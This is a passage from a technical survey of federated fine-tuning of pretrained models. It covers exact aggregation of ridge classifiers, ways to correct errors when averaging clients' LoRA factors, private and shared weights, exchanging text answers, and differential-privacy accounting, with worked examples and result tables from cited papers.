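Here Xᵀ is the transpose of X, and I is the identity matrix. Every entry of XᵀX and XᵀY is a sum over examples, so the server can build both matrices from separate contributions:

XᵀX = X₁ᵀX₁ + … + X_mᵀX_m and XᵀY = X₁ᵀY₁ + … + X_mᵀY_m

Each client makes one pass over its data and sends its two matrices to the server, which adds them up and solves for W. The result is the same as if all the data were pooled, however the examples are split among clients, because regrouping the terms of a sum does not change the total.

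For example, suppose there are two features and λ = 2. Client 1 has only cats, with features (2, 1) and (1, 0). Client 2 has only dogs, with features (0, 1) and (1, 2).

1. Client 1 sends X₁ᵀX₁, whose rows are (5, 2) and (2, 1). Its column of X₁ᵀY₁ for cats is (3, 1), and its column for dogs is zero.
2. Client 2 sends X₂ᵀX₂, whose rows are (1, 2) and (2, 5). Its column for cats is zero, and its column for dogs is (1, 3).
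3. The server adds the matrices to get rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Adding λI makes them (8, 4) and (4, 8).
4. Solving gives output weights of (5/12, −1/12) for cats and (−1/12, 5/12) for dogs.

If each client had solved its own problem and the server had averaged the answers, the cat weights would have been (0.21, 0.03) instead of (0.42, −0.08). The second weight would not be negative because client 1 has no dogs, so nothing in its data pushes that weight below zero.

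*VAFL* (2026) lists several methods of this kind, including Fed3R, which fits a ridge classifier on frozen pretrained features. *AFL* (He, Tong and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant in which each client sends its own regression solution and its feature matrix X_iᵀX_i, and the server combines them by formula. These carry the same information as X_iᵀX_i and X_iᵀY_i, because multiplying the matrix (with the client's penalty included) by the solution recovers X_iᵀY_i. The server then removes the clients' penalties to get the pooled solution without any penalty.

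He and colleagues compared this with FedAvg on CIFAR-100, using 100 clients and the same frozen ResNet-18 for both, so FedAvg also trained only the last layer. A smaller α means more uneven label mixes.

| Split of the data | FedAvg (%) | Exact solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 57.89 | 58.56 |
| α = 1 | 57.72 | 58.56 |
| α = 0.1 | 56.57 | 58.56 |
| α = 0.01 | 33.09 | 58.56 |
| α = 0.005 | 24.74 | 58.56 |

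The FedAvg column shows that good frozen features alone do not remove the effect of heterogeneity. Training a linear output layer is a convex problem, so the two-client example of drift applies to it almost directly. FedAvg's accuracy also fell as the number of clients grew, from 56.57% with 100 to 41.01% with 1,000 at α = 0.1, while the exact solution stayed the same. The exact method took about four minutes in total, compared with more than eight hours for the methods that needed many rounds.

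The solution is exact only in that it matches pooled training with the same features and loss, and a different loss can do better. On CIFAR-100 splits where each client had only a few classes, the drift-correcting method FedDyn reached 59.34% and 61.09% accuracy, compared with 58.56% for the exact method.

The exact method's accuracy is limited by the frozen features, which client data cannot improve. Replacing ResNet-18 with ViT-B-16, a larger vision transformer, raised its CIFAR-100 accuracy from 58.56% to 75.45%. *Single-Round Scalable Analytic Federated Learning* (2025) identifies the restriction to a single linear layer as the method's main limit. He et al. suggest passing the features through a fixed nonlinear function first, or solving a regression for each layer in turn. They also note that the server has to wait for every client. Because the contributions add up, though, it could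 compute a provisional answer and add late clients' contributions afterwards. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to medical images that can have several labels at once.

The method suits classification much better than text generation. With 4,096 features, XᵀX has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which is manageable. But to predict the next token from a vocabulary of 32,000, a client would also have to send an XᵀY with 131 million entries, far more than the 8.4 million LoRA weights in the Llama-2-7B example. An exact pooled solution also doesn't help clients that need different answers to the same input.

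### Weights that stay with the client

If each client keeps some weights private, it can combine what all the clients learned with a part that fits only its own data. In one version of Iacob and colleagues' pretraining method, for instance, the token embeddings were private and the rest of the network was shared.

LoRA's two matrices, A and B, can also be treated differently from each other. *DECA* describes two such methods. In FedSA-LoRA, clients send only A and keep B. In FFA-LoRA, A stays frozen at its random starting values, and clients train and send only B. For a square weight matrix, either method halves the traffic. Freezing A also avoids an error that arises when the server averages A and B separately. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) proposes Fed-ALoRA, which shares only part of each client's LoRA weights. It was tested on LLaMA2-7B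 and Qwen2-7B with eight clients, each holding a different language task. Compared with averaging the full LoRA weights, it had a higher mean score and more even results across clients, with half the communication.

A client can instead train two complete sets of LoRA weights, one shared and one private, and mix them at the end. The formula that Zou and colleagues used for their blended models treats each set of weights as a noisy estimate of the client's ideal weights. Let a be the total variance of the federated weights, b that of the private weights and c the covariance between them. A mixture with share λ of the federated weights has variance

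λ²a + (1 − λ)²b + 2λ(1 − λ)c

A client can mix its own model with the federated one. The variance of the mixture's error is smallest when the federated model's share is λ = (b − c)/(a + b − 2c), where a and b are the error variances of the federated and local models and c is the covariance of their errors. With a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0.5, the client should take 2.5/3, or 83%, from the federated model. The mixture's variance is then 0.92, lower than either model's alone. Clients estimate the variances from how sharply the loss responds to changes in the weights, so they don't have to test a range of mixtures. The formula assumes that the two models lie in one loss basin and that their errors follow a joint normal distribution. Each client also has to train twice, although it sends only the shared weights over the network.

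*Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models* (Kim, 2026) compares keeping one shared starting model on the server with keeping a separate one for each natural group of clients. It tests this on reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. People disagree about such preferences, so clients need different outputs for the same input. When clients could fine-tune long enough on their own data, the single shared model led to better personal models, including when the groups were of unequal size.

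Clients may gain less from sharing any parameters as the pretrained model improves. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 with full fine-tuning and non-IID clients, federated training beat training alone by 20.3 points for the smallest vision transformer and 7.7 for the largest. In a separate comparison using adapters, where every client had images of all the classes, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest model and 8.1 for the largest.

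FedYolo, a method for clients working on several unrelated tasks, falls between fully shared and fully private weights. All clients load the same frozen model, and each task has its own adapters and output layer, which the server averages only across the clients working on that task. With four image tasks, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about the same as when training on CIFAR-100 alone, whereas FedAvg over all the weights lost accuracy as the number of tasks grew, especially with the smaller models.

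### Clients that cannot hold the whole model

Adapters and LoRA do not help an organisation that cannot fit the frozen model on its hardware. Storing the frozen weights at lower precision, as QLoRA does, is one remedy. Zhu and colleagues propose another, in which the server first makes smaller versions of the model:

1. The server approximates each chosen weight matrix W by a product UV of two thinner matrices, using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation of a given rank. Weaker clients get a lower rank r.
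2. Each client inserts a trainable r by r matrix Σ between the two, so the layer becomes UΣV. It trains only Σ and sends only Σ.
3. The server averages Σ among clients with the same rank.
4. For each rank, it multiplies out UΣV to recover a matrix of the original size, and then averages these matrices across the ranks.
5. The averaged model labels some data held by the server, and the full model trains on those labels. A second term in the loss rewards the full model for keeping its own confident predictions, so that it does not copy errors that come from the compression.

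For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 1,024 would halve the storage. Σ would then have about 1.05 million entries, eight times as many as LoRA at rank 16, so the method would save memory but require more communication.

Zhu and colleagues report that the clients' compressed models use about half the GPU memory of the full model, and that the method beats other federated methods on language and image-and-text benchmarks with both IID and non-IID clients. On several benchmarks, the compressed models were at least as accurate as the uncompressed model. However, the uncompressed model was not fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show how much compression reduces accuracy relative to fine-tuning the full model.

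### Exchanging answers instead of weights

Clients can also train weights without sending any of them. Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, have clients share the text that their models write. Each round of their method, FedCoFiT, works as follows:

1. Each client fine-tunes its own model on its private data and then answers a common list of public prompts.
2. The server converts every answer into a vector that represents its meaning and groups similar answers to each prompt.
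3. It picks the largest group and selects the real answer closest to the group's centre.
4. It sends the selected answers to all the clients, which add them to their training data.

The traffic from exchanging text answers depends on the number of prompts and the length of the answers, not on model size. With 1,024 prompts and 128-token answers at two bytes per token, a client uploads and downloads about half a megabyte in total per round. LoRA at rank 32 on all the main matrices of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would require about 5.5 gigabytes per client, roughly 10,000 times as much. Abourayya and colleagues give a ratio of 1,006, but they divide one client's LoRA traffic by the text traffic of ten clients.

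In the experiments, ten clients fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on Dolly, and the models were scored on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The table includes FLoRA, which stacks LoRA matrices instead of averaging them.

| Method | IFEval score | Total traffic (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled LoRA training | 54.18 | – |
| Averaged LoRA | 50.37 | 3.13 |
| FLoRA | 53.29 | 20.63 |
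| FedCoFiT | 54.36 | 0.006 |

FedCoFiT clients exchange only text, so they can use different LoRA ranks or even different models. When ten TinyLlama clients used ranks of 8, 16 and 32, FedCoFiT scored 51.20 on the same test and FLoRA scored 49.87. Ordinary averaging was impossible with these mixed ranks.

The choice of public prompts probably favoured FedCoFiT in these tests, because the 500 prompts came from the same dataset as the private training data, although the clients did not train on them. A group of hospitals may have no public questions that resemble its own records so closely. Abourayya and colleagues found that results held up when they took the prompts from other instruction datasets but got worse with chat-format prompts or very few prompts. Choosing the most common answer also works against a client whose correct answer differs from the other clients' answers.

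## Averaging low-rank updates

A client that trains LoRA weights sends the server two small matrices whose product is the change to its model. The simplest method is to average each matrix separately across clients. The product of these averages differs from the average of the clients' changes, and several groups have proposed fixes.

LoRA adds a correction BA to a frozen weight matrix W, where B has r columns and A has r rows. (Most implementations also multiply BA by a constant, α/r.) Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Because only B starts at zero, the first step changes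 B alone, and the random numbers in A determine which changes to W are possible in that step.

### Random weights inside a pretrained start

A federated run that begins with a pretrained model therefore still starts with some random weights. Suppose ten clients each draw their own A. For simplicity, suppose they all have the same gradient G and take one step with learning rate η. Client i then has B_i = −ηGA_iᵀ and a correction of −ηGA_iᵀA_i. Averaged over the random draws, A_iᵀA_i is a multiple of the identity matrix, so each correction points on average along −G, the correct direction. But the entries of Ā, the average of the ten independent matrices, have a tenth of the variance, so the averaged factors give −ηGĀᵀĀ, which is about a tenth of the correct step.

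The server can avoid this loss with almost no overhead by sending every client the same A, or the random seed that generates it. This detail is easy to miss. *FLoRA* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes plain averaging with clients initialising their LoRA matrices locally.

A similar problem can arise between rounds, because many pairs of factors have the same product. For example, the one-number factor pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, so they give the same model. But a small gradient step on factors a and b changes their product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. With the same data and learning rate, the step would move the second model about fifty times as far. A server that rebuilds the factors from their product can therefore change how the clients learn without changing the model.

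In FlexLoRA, the server averages the clients' products BA, uses singular value decomposition to find the closest matrix of rank r, and splits the result into a new B and A. Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on RoBERTa-Large with three clients in *FedPA-LoRA*. Plain averaging had the largest averaging error and changed the clients' factors least from one round to the next, while FlexLoRA had a much smaller error and changed them most. The effect on accuracy is less clear. Across five GLUE tasks with ten clients, mean accuracy was 80.9% for FlexLoRA and 85.2% for plain averaging, but the whole difference came from one task on which FlexLoRA's scores varied widely between runs.

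The harm is much clearer when clients restart LoRA every round. *Exact Aggregation for Federated and Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Singhal, Ponkshe and Vepakomma, 2024) compares three ways to continue after an exact average, using RoBERTa-base on six GLUE tasks. The mean score was 84.4 when clients continued from the averaged factors, 78.4 when each client kept its own factors, and 53.5 when every client drew a new A and reset B to zero. Plain averaging, which is inexact but also continues from the averaged factors, scored 83.4. In this experiment, how clients started the next round affected the score far more than whether the average was exact.

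### The mean of the products

Suppose two clients have the one-number factors (B, A) = (1, 2) and (3, 4). Their corrections BA are 2 and 12, so the mean correction is 7. Averaging the factors separately gives 2 and 3, whose product is 6.

Suppose two clients' factors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each pair multiplies to 1, so both clients learned the same correction, and the average should also be 1. But averaging the factors separately gives (0, 0), so the server's correction is 0.

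The size of the error follows from an identity. If B̄ and Ā are the averages weighted by the clients' shares p_i, then

p₁B₁A₁ + … + p_mB_mA_m = B̄Ā + p₁(B₁ − B̄)(A₁ − Ā) + … + p_m(B_m − B̄)(A_m − Ā)

Everything after B̄Ā is the covariance between the two factors across clients. This covariance is 1 in both examples, and it is zero whenever all clients have the same A or the same B.

The second example can arise when clients draw their initial values of a separately at random. Suppose each client minimises (1/2)(ba − 1)², starting with b = 0 and a small a. Training takes both factors to about 1 if a starts positive and to about −1 if it starts negative. Clients that start from the same a end up with the same signs.

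When clients begin each round from the same factors, their factors differ only because of that round's local training. If the deviations in both factors halve, their product falls to a quarter, so the error should shrink quickly as local training gets shorter. Consistent with this, Singhal and colleagues found that the error grew with the number of local epochs and shrank over successive rounds. It was also larger in the early layers than in the later ones.

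Wang, Shen and colleagues instead describe the problem as noise from cross terms such as B₁A₂, which appear when the averaged factors are multiplied out and combine one client's B with another client's A. They say this noise outgrows the real update as the number of clients rises. This description is misleading when the clients share a starting point. If ten clients have identical factors, the averaged product is exactly right, and nine tenths of it comes from cross terms.

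The mean of m rank-r corrections can have a rank as high as mr, so no method can always average them exactly and return a rank-r pair. Each fix therefore sends more data, restricts what clients can learn, or leaves a smaller error.

### Freezing A

FFA-LoRA trains only B. If all clients share the same frozen A, the covariance between A and B across clients is zero, so multiplying the averaged B by A gives exactly the average of the clients' updates.

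Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning*, tested FFA-LoRA on RoBERTa-Large with three clients, 1,000 rounds and ten local steps per round. With IID data, plain averaging scored 86.9% on MNLI and FFA-LoRA scored 87.1%. When 90% of each client's examples came from a single class, plain averaging scored 82.0% and FFA-LoRA 85.1%. Over 20 runs, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for plain averaging and 1.1 for FFA-LoRA, so plain averaging probably failed badly in a few runs and did well in the rest. On SST-2, a sentiment task, the two methods tied even with uneven labels. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-7B scored 17.1% with FFA-LoRA and 15.7% with ordinary LoRA. FFA-LoRA's advantage was much larger when clients added noise for differential privacy.

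The drawback is that every row of the correction must be a combination of the r random rows of A. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 16 random directions capture on average 16/4,096, or 0.4%, of the squared length of a given direction. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the ideal correction lies partly outside the span of these rows, a gap remains no matter how long the clients train. Training can still succeed, since a large network usually has many corrections that work.

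Most later comparisons favour training both factors. *Decentralized Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests ten clients that have non-IID data and exchange updates without a server. Freezing A lowered the score in every comparison. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) also reports that freezing generally lowers accuracy, though it can help when clients add noise for privacy.

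Sun and colleagues proved that as the constant α grows, ordinary LoRA training approaches FFA-LoRA, because A barely moves from its starting values. Plain averaging should then become nearly exact, but the clients would be as restricted in what they can learn as with FFA-LoRA. RoLoRA trains B in one round and A in the next, so each round's average is exact and both factors change over time.

### Sending the exact average

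FedEx-LoRA, Singhal and colleagues' method, lets clients train both factors and puts the missing covariance into the frozen weights:

1. Each client trains A and B and uploads both.
2. The server computes B̄ and Ā, and the residual, which is the mean of the products minus B̄Ā.
3. It sends the clients all three.
4. Each client adds the residual to W and continues training from B̄ and Ā.

The model is now W plus the exact mean correction. In the first example above, the residual is 1, which turns 6 into 7. In the second, the residual is also 1 and the model is again correct, but the clients continue from factors that are both 0. Both gradients are then zero, so the pair can never learn anything more. Real factors rarely cancel so completely, but an exact average can still be a poor starting point for further training.

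Uploads stay the same size, but with m clients and rank-r updates the residual can have rank mr, so a download can be up to m + 1 times as large as under plain averaging, or four times with three clients. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 16, the residual's factors for 128 clients could be as large as the full matrix. Singhal and colleagues report only a small increase in total traffic, but their totals include the first download of the whole model. They suggest sending a lower-rank approximation of the residual when there are many clients.

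They tested the method with three clients and randomly split data. The table shows mean scores.

| Model and test | Pooled | FedEx-LoRA | Plain averaging | FFA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, eight commonsense tests | 86.4 | 86.0 | 83.6 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 62.8 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B, GSM8K | 76.3 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, six GLUE tasks | 84.3 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 82.1 |

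The three larger models trained for one epoch and the server averaged once, so no later round could compensate for the averaging error. With RoBERTa-base, which trained for 50 rounds, plain averaging was only a point behind. *Task-agnostic Low-rank Residual Adaptation for Efficient Federated Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies the same correction to federated continual learning and weights clients as in FedAvg.

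FLoRA computes the exact average by stacking the clients' factors instead of averaging them. The server places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices, each multiplied by p_i, on top of one another. In the first example, B becomes (1, 3) and A becomes a column with entries 1 and 2, so the product is 1 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. Each client adds the stacked product to its frozen weights and starts the next round with a new random A and a zero B. Stacking also works when clients use different ranks.

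With ten clients each sending a rank-16 update, the stacked factors have rank 160, so each download is ten times as large as under plain averaging. This is why FLoRA used so much more traffic than averaged LoRA in the previous section's comparison with FedCoFiT.

Wang, Shen and colleagues tested FLoRA with ten non-IID clients on TinyLlama and two 7-billion-weight Llama models. The original Llama, tuned on the Wizard instructions, scored 4.21 out of ten on MT-bench with FLoRA and 3.07 with plain averaging. On MMLU, the same model scored 34.3% with FLoRA and 33.4% with plain averaging. TinyLlama tuned on Dolly scored 30.8% on MMLU with FLoRA and 16.4% with plain averaging. The second score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so something other than averaging error probably went wrong in that run.

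These runs lasted only one to three rounds, so they hardly tested the effect of restarting LoRA each round. *Heterogeneous Federated Fine-Tuning with Parallel One-Rank Adaptation* (Zhang, Hu and Xu, 2026) tested FLoRA with 50 to 200 clients, a tenth of which took part in each round. On the Natural Instructions language tasks, FLoRA finished at 33.8, exactly the untuned model's score, while plain averaging reached 66.9. FLoRA's score was identical in all three repeats, which suggests a fault in the setup may have contributed. On BERT-base, where training did change the scores, FLoRA averaged 47.8 on GLUE against 81.1 for plain averaging, though its clients had a lower average rank. Together with Singhal and colleagues' restart experiment, this is good evidence that FLoRA suits runs of one or two rounds better than long ones.

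### Aligning the clients' factors

If R is a rotation matrix, then (BR)(RᵀA) = BA, so two clients can learn the same correction with factors that differ by a rotation. Suppose both clients' corrections equal the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and client 2's factors are rotated by an angle θ relative to client 1's. Multiplying the averaged factors then gives (1 + cos θ)/2 times the shared correction, which is half the correction at 90 degrees and zero at 180 degrees.

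Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, have each client undo such rotations before uploading:

1. After local training, the client finds the rotation that brings its A as close as possible to the previous round's averaged A. In every second round it aligns B instead.
2. It moves only part of the way towards that rotation, because in early rounds the averaged factors are still an unreliable guide.
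3. It applies the rotation to both factors, which leaves their product unchanged, and uploads them.
4. The server averages the factors as usual.

The calculation involves only an r by r matrix, and the traffic is the same as for plain averaging. The average is still not exact, because clients that have learned different corrections will have different factors even after alignment. Alignment cannot help at rank one, because the method excludes reflections and the only remaining rotation changes nothing. The factor pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), for example, still cancel.

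On five GLUE tasks with RoBERTa-Large, alignment reduced the averaging error by a factor of 9 to 27. Average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.3% with three clients and from 76.8% to 87.3% with 50. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues had clients rotate their factors at random before averaging, accuracy on MNLI fell to 31.8%, about chance for three answers. Misalignment can therefore make a run fail, but ordinary clients with the same starting factors scored far better, so they must stay fairly well aligned without an alignment step.

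### Keeping factors on the client

Jeon and colleagues' method, FedPA-LoRA, from August 2026, tries to reduce the averaging error without disturbing the clients' factors. Each client keeps its own A and B for the whole run. The server's model acts only as a reference:

1. The client trains its own factors on its usual loss plus the penalty (λ/2)‖B_iA_i − B_gA_g‖², where B_g and A_g are the server's factors. The penalty compares products, so it doesn't matter how each side splits them.
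2. The client uploads its factors and also keeps them for the next round.
3. The server finds the closest rank-r matrix to the mean of the products. It works from the factors, so it never has to build the full matrix.
4. It sends the result to the clients as the next reference.

With ten clients and labels split unevenly among them, FedPA-LoRA averaged 91.5% on five GLUE tasks, compared with 86.6% for RoLoRA, 85.7% for FedRot-LoRA and 85.2% for plain averaging. But FedPA-LoRA's clients kept their own output layers, while the other three methods produced one shared model. In a test on MNLI with three clients, FedPA-LoRA scored 90.6% with the private output layers and 87.1% without them, against 86.9% for plain averaging, so most of the gain depends on personalisation.

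Two text-generation tests give a fairer comparison because they had no private output layers. On GSM8K, with three IID clients, Llama 3 8B scored 46.7% with FedPA-LoRA and 43.2% with plain averaging. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the scores were 41.2% and 40.2% respectively, with six clients that each had code in a different language.

FedPA-LoRA also needs clients to take part repeatedly, because they store their factors between rounds. Jeon and colleagues tested it with as few as 10% of 50 clients in each round, but over 250 rounds each client would still take part about 25 times. The method therefore suits hospitals or banks better than phones that may take part only once.

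### Clients with different ranks

A client with little memory may need a lower rank than the others. Its matrices have different shapes from theirs, so the server cannot average them directly. HetLoRA pads the smaller matrices with zeros to match the largest, averages them across clients, and truncates the result to each client's rank.

Padding also introduces an error. Wang, Shen and colleagues used ten clients with ranks from 64 down to 4, and only one client had components 33 to 64. If all clients are weighted equally, averaging with the padded zeros divides both of that client's factors by ten for these components, so their contribution to the product shrinks to a hundredth instead of a tenth. With truncation, a client of rank 4 also starts the next round without most of what the federation has learned.

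In their tests, the original Llama tuned on Alpaca, an instruction dataset, scored 8.0% on MMLU with padding and 29.5% with FLoRA. The 8.0% is far below guessing, which again suggests a broken run. With TinyLlama on the same data, the two methods almost tied, at 29.6% and 29.7%.

Zhang, Hu and Xu's method, Fed-PLoRA, starts from the fact that a rank-R product is a sum of R rank-one products, each made from one column of B and one row of A:

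1. The server sends all R column-and-row pairs to every client.
2. A client that can afford rank r_i picks r_i pairs at random. It multiplies out the remaining pairs and adds the result to its frozen weights for that round.
3. It trains and uploads only the pairs it picked.
4. The server averages each pair over the clients that trained it.

Every client therefore starts from the complete shared model, and no average includes padded zeros. Some averaging error remains within each pair, because the clients that trained it may have learned different values for both the column and the row. Each client uploads only as many pairs as its rank but downloads all R pairs.

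The table compares Fed-PLoRA with other methods for mixed ranks. The highest rank was 16 in the first two columns and 8 in the third. The plain-averaging rows show what clients could reach if they all used the same rank.

| Method | Natural Instructions, non-IID (Llama-1B) | GLUE, IID (BERT-base) | Financial text, IID (Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, all at the highest rank | 61.3 | 81.1 | 52.2 |
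| Plain averaging, all at half that rank | 60.6 | 79.6 | 52.1 |
| Fed-PLoRA | 60.8 | 79.9 | 53.3 |
| HetLoRA | 58.8 | 73.6 | 50.7 |
| FlexLoRA | 53.5 | 65.3 | 52.4 |
| FLoRA | 33.8 | 47.8 | 44.8 |

Fed-PLoRA did about as well as plain averaging with every client using half the highest rank. If all the clients can manage that rank, there is little reason to give them different ranks.

Jeon and colleagues found a different ranking on RoBERTa-Large. With 20 clients at ranks 2, 4 and 16, HetLoRA averaged 85.4% on GLUE and Fed-PLoRA 77.6%. FedPA-LoRA reached 92.3%, but it again had the advantage of private output layers. On GSM8K, where no method had that advantage, FedPA-LoRA scored 50.2%, Fed-PLoRA 43.2% and HetLoRA 42.3%.

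### Costs, and how plain averaging compares

The next table assumes m clients that all use rank r, and gives traffic relative to plain averaging.

| Method | Is the average exact? | Upload | Download | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 1 | 1 | Error grows with local training |
| FFA-LoRA | Yes | 1/2 | 1/2 | Corrections limited to fixed random directions |
| FedEx-LoRA | Yes | 1 | Up to m + 1 | Large downloads with many clients |
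| FLoRA | Yes | 1 | Up to m | LoRA restarts every round |
| FedRot-LoRA | No, but closer | 1 | 1 | No effect at rank one |
| FedPA-LoRA | Closest rank-r matrix | 1 | 1 | Clients must keep their factors |

Each of these methods beat plain averaging in the paper that proposed it, so comparisons by other teams are more informative. Zhang, Kim et al. and Jeon et al. both tested several methods on RoBERTa-Large, with 50 clients, rank 4 and the same degree of label skew, and on Llama 3 8B for programming. The table shows accuracy on MNLI and the share of HumanEval problems solved, both in per cent.

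| Method | MNLI, Zhang, Kim and colleagues | MNLI, Jeon and colleagues | HumanEval, Zhang, Kim and colleagues | HumanEval, Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.3 | 87.7 | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| FFA-LoRA | 70.1 | 86.0 | 38.5 | 39.0 |
| RoLoRA | 79.8 | 88.2 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| FedRot-LoRA | 85.9 | 87.8 | 40.9 | 40.2 |

FedRot-LoRA scored much the same in both sets of experiments, but plain averaging scored 20 points higher on MNLI in Jeon and colleagues' runs than in Zhang, Kim and colleagues' runs, which removed almost all of FedRot-LoRA's advantage. Zhang, Kim and colleagues also tried the learning rates that Jeon and colleagues chose for plain averaging, so a narrower search does not explain the gap. One possible cause is the amount of local training. Zhang, Kim and colleagues describe 20 local epochs per round, while Jeon and colleagues describe 20 local updates. If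 both are literal, Zhang, Kim and colleagues' clients drifted much further. But 20 epochs in each of 250 rounds would mean 5,000 passes over the data, which is unlikely.

Plain averaging remains a strong default when clients share the same A, use the same rank and train briefly between many rounds. In Jeon and colleagues' GLUE tests with ten clients, it stayed within about a point and a half of RoLoRA, the best of the other single-model methods. Zou and colleagues still use it to build the shared model they blend with each client's own. The case for correcting the averaging error is strongest when clients train for a long time before a single average. In Singhal and colleagues' tests of that setting on Mistral-7B, adding the exact residual improved the score by almost six points. With only a few clients, that gain justifies the larger download.

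The evidence on data skew comes mostly from experiments with RoBERTa-Large and artificial label mixes. Experiments with larger language models usually used IID data, or three to ten clients and few rounds. None of these comparisons tests a large language model over many rounds with clients that need different answers to the same input.

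## Privacy and trust when the starting weights come from elsewhere

Language models memorise parts of their training text, so the finished model can reveal some of the clients' data even though the clients keep that data themselves. Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise during training. The noise lowers accuracy, but starting from pretrained weights can recover much of the loss. The clients then have to trust weights that someone else trained, often on data the clients have never seen.

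### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under client-level privacy, adding or removing all of one client's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Here ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 1.77 the factor is about 6. At ε = 18.71 it is over 100 million, which guarantees very little, although actual leaks may be far smaller than the guarantee allows.

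The federated loop changes as follows:

1. Each client trains as usual. If its update is longer than a fixed clip norm C, the client shrinks it to length C. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every entry of the sum. The number z is the noise multiplier.
3. The server divides by the number of clients and updates the model.
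4. An accounting rule adds up the privacy loss over the rounds.

Clipping is necessary because noise can hide a client's contribution only if that contribution has a known maximum size.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two properties behind privacy accounting. Composition means that the privacy losses from repeated use of the same data add up to a calculable total. Post-processing means that further computation on a private result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the data again.

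Many systems measure privacy loss in zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy) because its values add across rounds. If the server draws fresh noise every round, each round adds 1/(2z²) to a participating client's loss, where z is the noise multiplier. With z = 7, a client that takes part in 20 rounds has a total loss of 20/98, or about 0.20. A zCDP value of ρ corresponds to an ε of at most ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

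Tuning the clip norm can also use up privacy budget. In the federated fine-tuning experiments on language models in *DP-LAC* (2026), competing methods that needed tuning got only a third of the budget for each run, so that the total including tuning stayed about the same.

### What a pretrained start saves

A model that starts close to a good solution needs fewer rounds, so it uses less of the privacy budget. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, reached a given accuracy in about 1,000 fewer rounds with the same noise multiplier when they were pretrained on web text from C4.

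If a million phones are available and each round uses 6,500 of them, each phone takes part about once every 153 rounds. That is up to 20 times in a run of 3,000 rounds and up to 14 times in a run of 2,000. With fresh noise in each round at z = 7, the shorter run reduces the privacy loss from 0.20 to 0.14. Gboard's algorithm, DP-FTRL, correlates the noise across rounds, which complicates the accounting, but its privacy loss also depends on how often and how closely together a phone takes part. One-shot training would use each client's data only once.

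Training fewer weights reduces the total noise, because the noise has one independent entry for each of the d trained weights and its length grows in proportion to √d. Clipping limits the length of the averaged update to C regardless of d. In the earlier rank-16 example, LoRA trains 128 times fewer weights than the full matrix has, so the noise is about 11 times shorter (√128). FFA-LoRA halves the number of trained weights, which shortens the noise by a further factor of about 1.4 (√2).

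The table gives the length of the noise added in one round, 7C√d/6,500, for 6,500 clients and z = 7. The Llama-2-7B rows use the LoRA set-up described earlier.

| What the clients train | Trained weights | Noise length, as a multiple of C |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Gboard model in 2023 | 2.4 million | 1.7 |
| Largest Gboard model in 2023 | 6.4 million | 2.7 |
| LoRA weights of Llama-2-7B | 8.4 million | 3.1 |
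| All weights of Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 90 |

Training can succeed even when the noise added for privacy is larger than the update, because useful updates from successive rounds add up while independent noise largely cancels. Judging by the size of the noise relative to the update, LoRA makes a model with seven billion weights about as hard to train privately as a phone keyboard model.

The number of clients matters just as much. Xu and colleagues got similar accuracy from 500 clients per round with z = 0.54 and from 6,500 clients with z = 7, because the noise in the average was the same. Ten hospitals are too few to average out the noise this way. Even with z = 1, which adds 0.5 to the zCDP privacy loss every round, the noise on the LoRA weights would have a length of 290 times C. Such groups would more naturally protect each patient record, which is a different guarantee from protecting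 each hospital.

Training fewer weights may also reduce the useful signal. Let q be the share of the ideal update's squared length that the trained weights can express. The signal then shrinks to √q of its former length, and the noise shrinks to the square root of the share of weights that clients train. If clients train one weight in 128 and q is also 1/128, both become about 11 times shorter and the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. If q is 10%, the signal becomes only about three times shorter, and the ratio improves 3.6 times. Choosing directions at random gives a q of 1/128 on average. In this simplified picture, any improvement has to come from pretrained features that concentrate the useful changes in a few directions.

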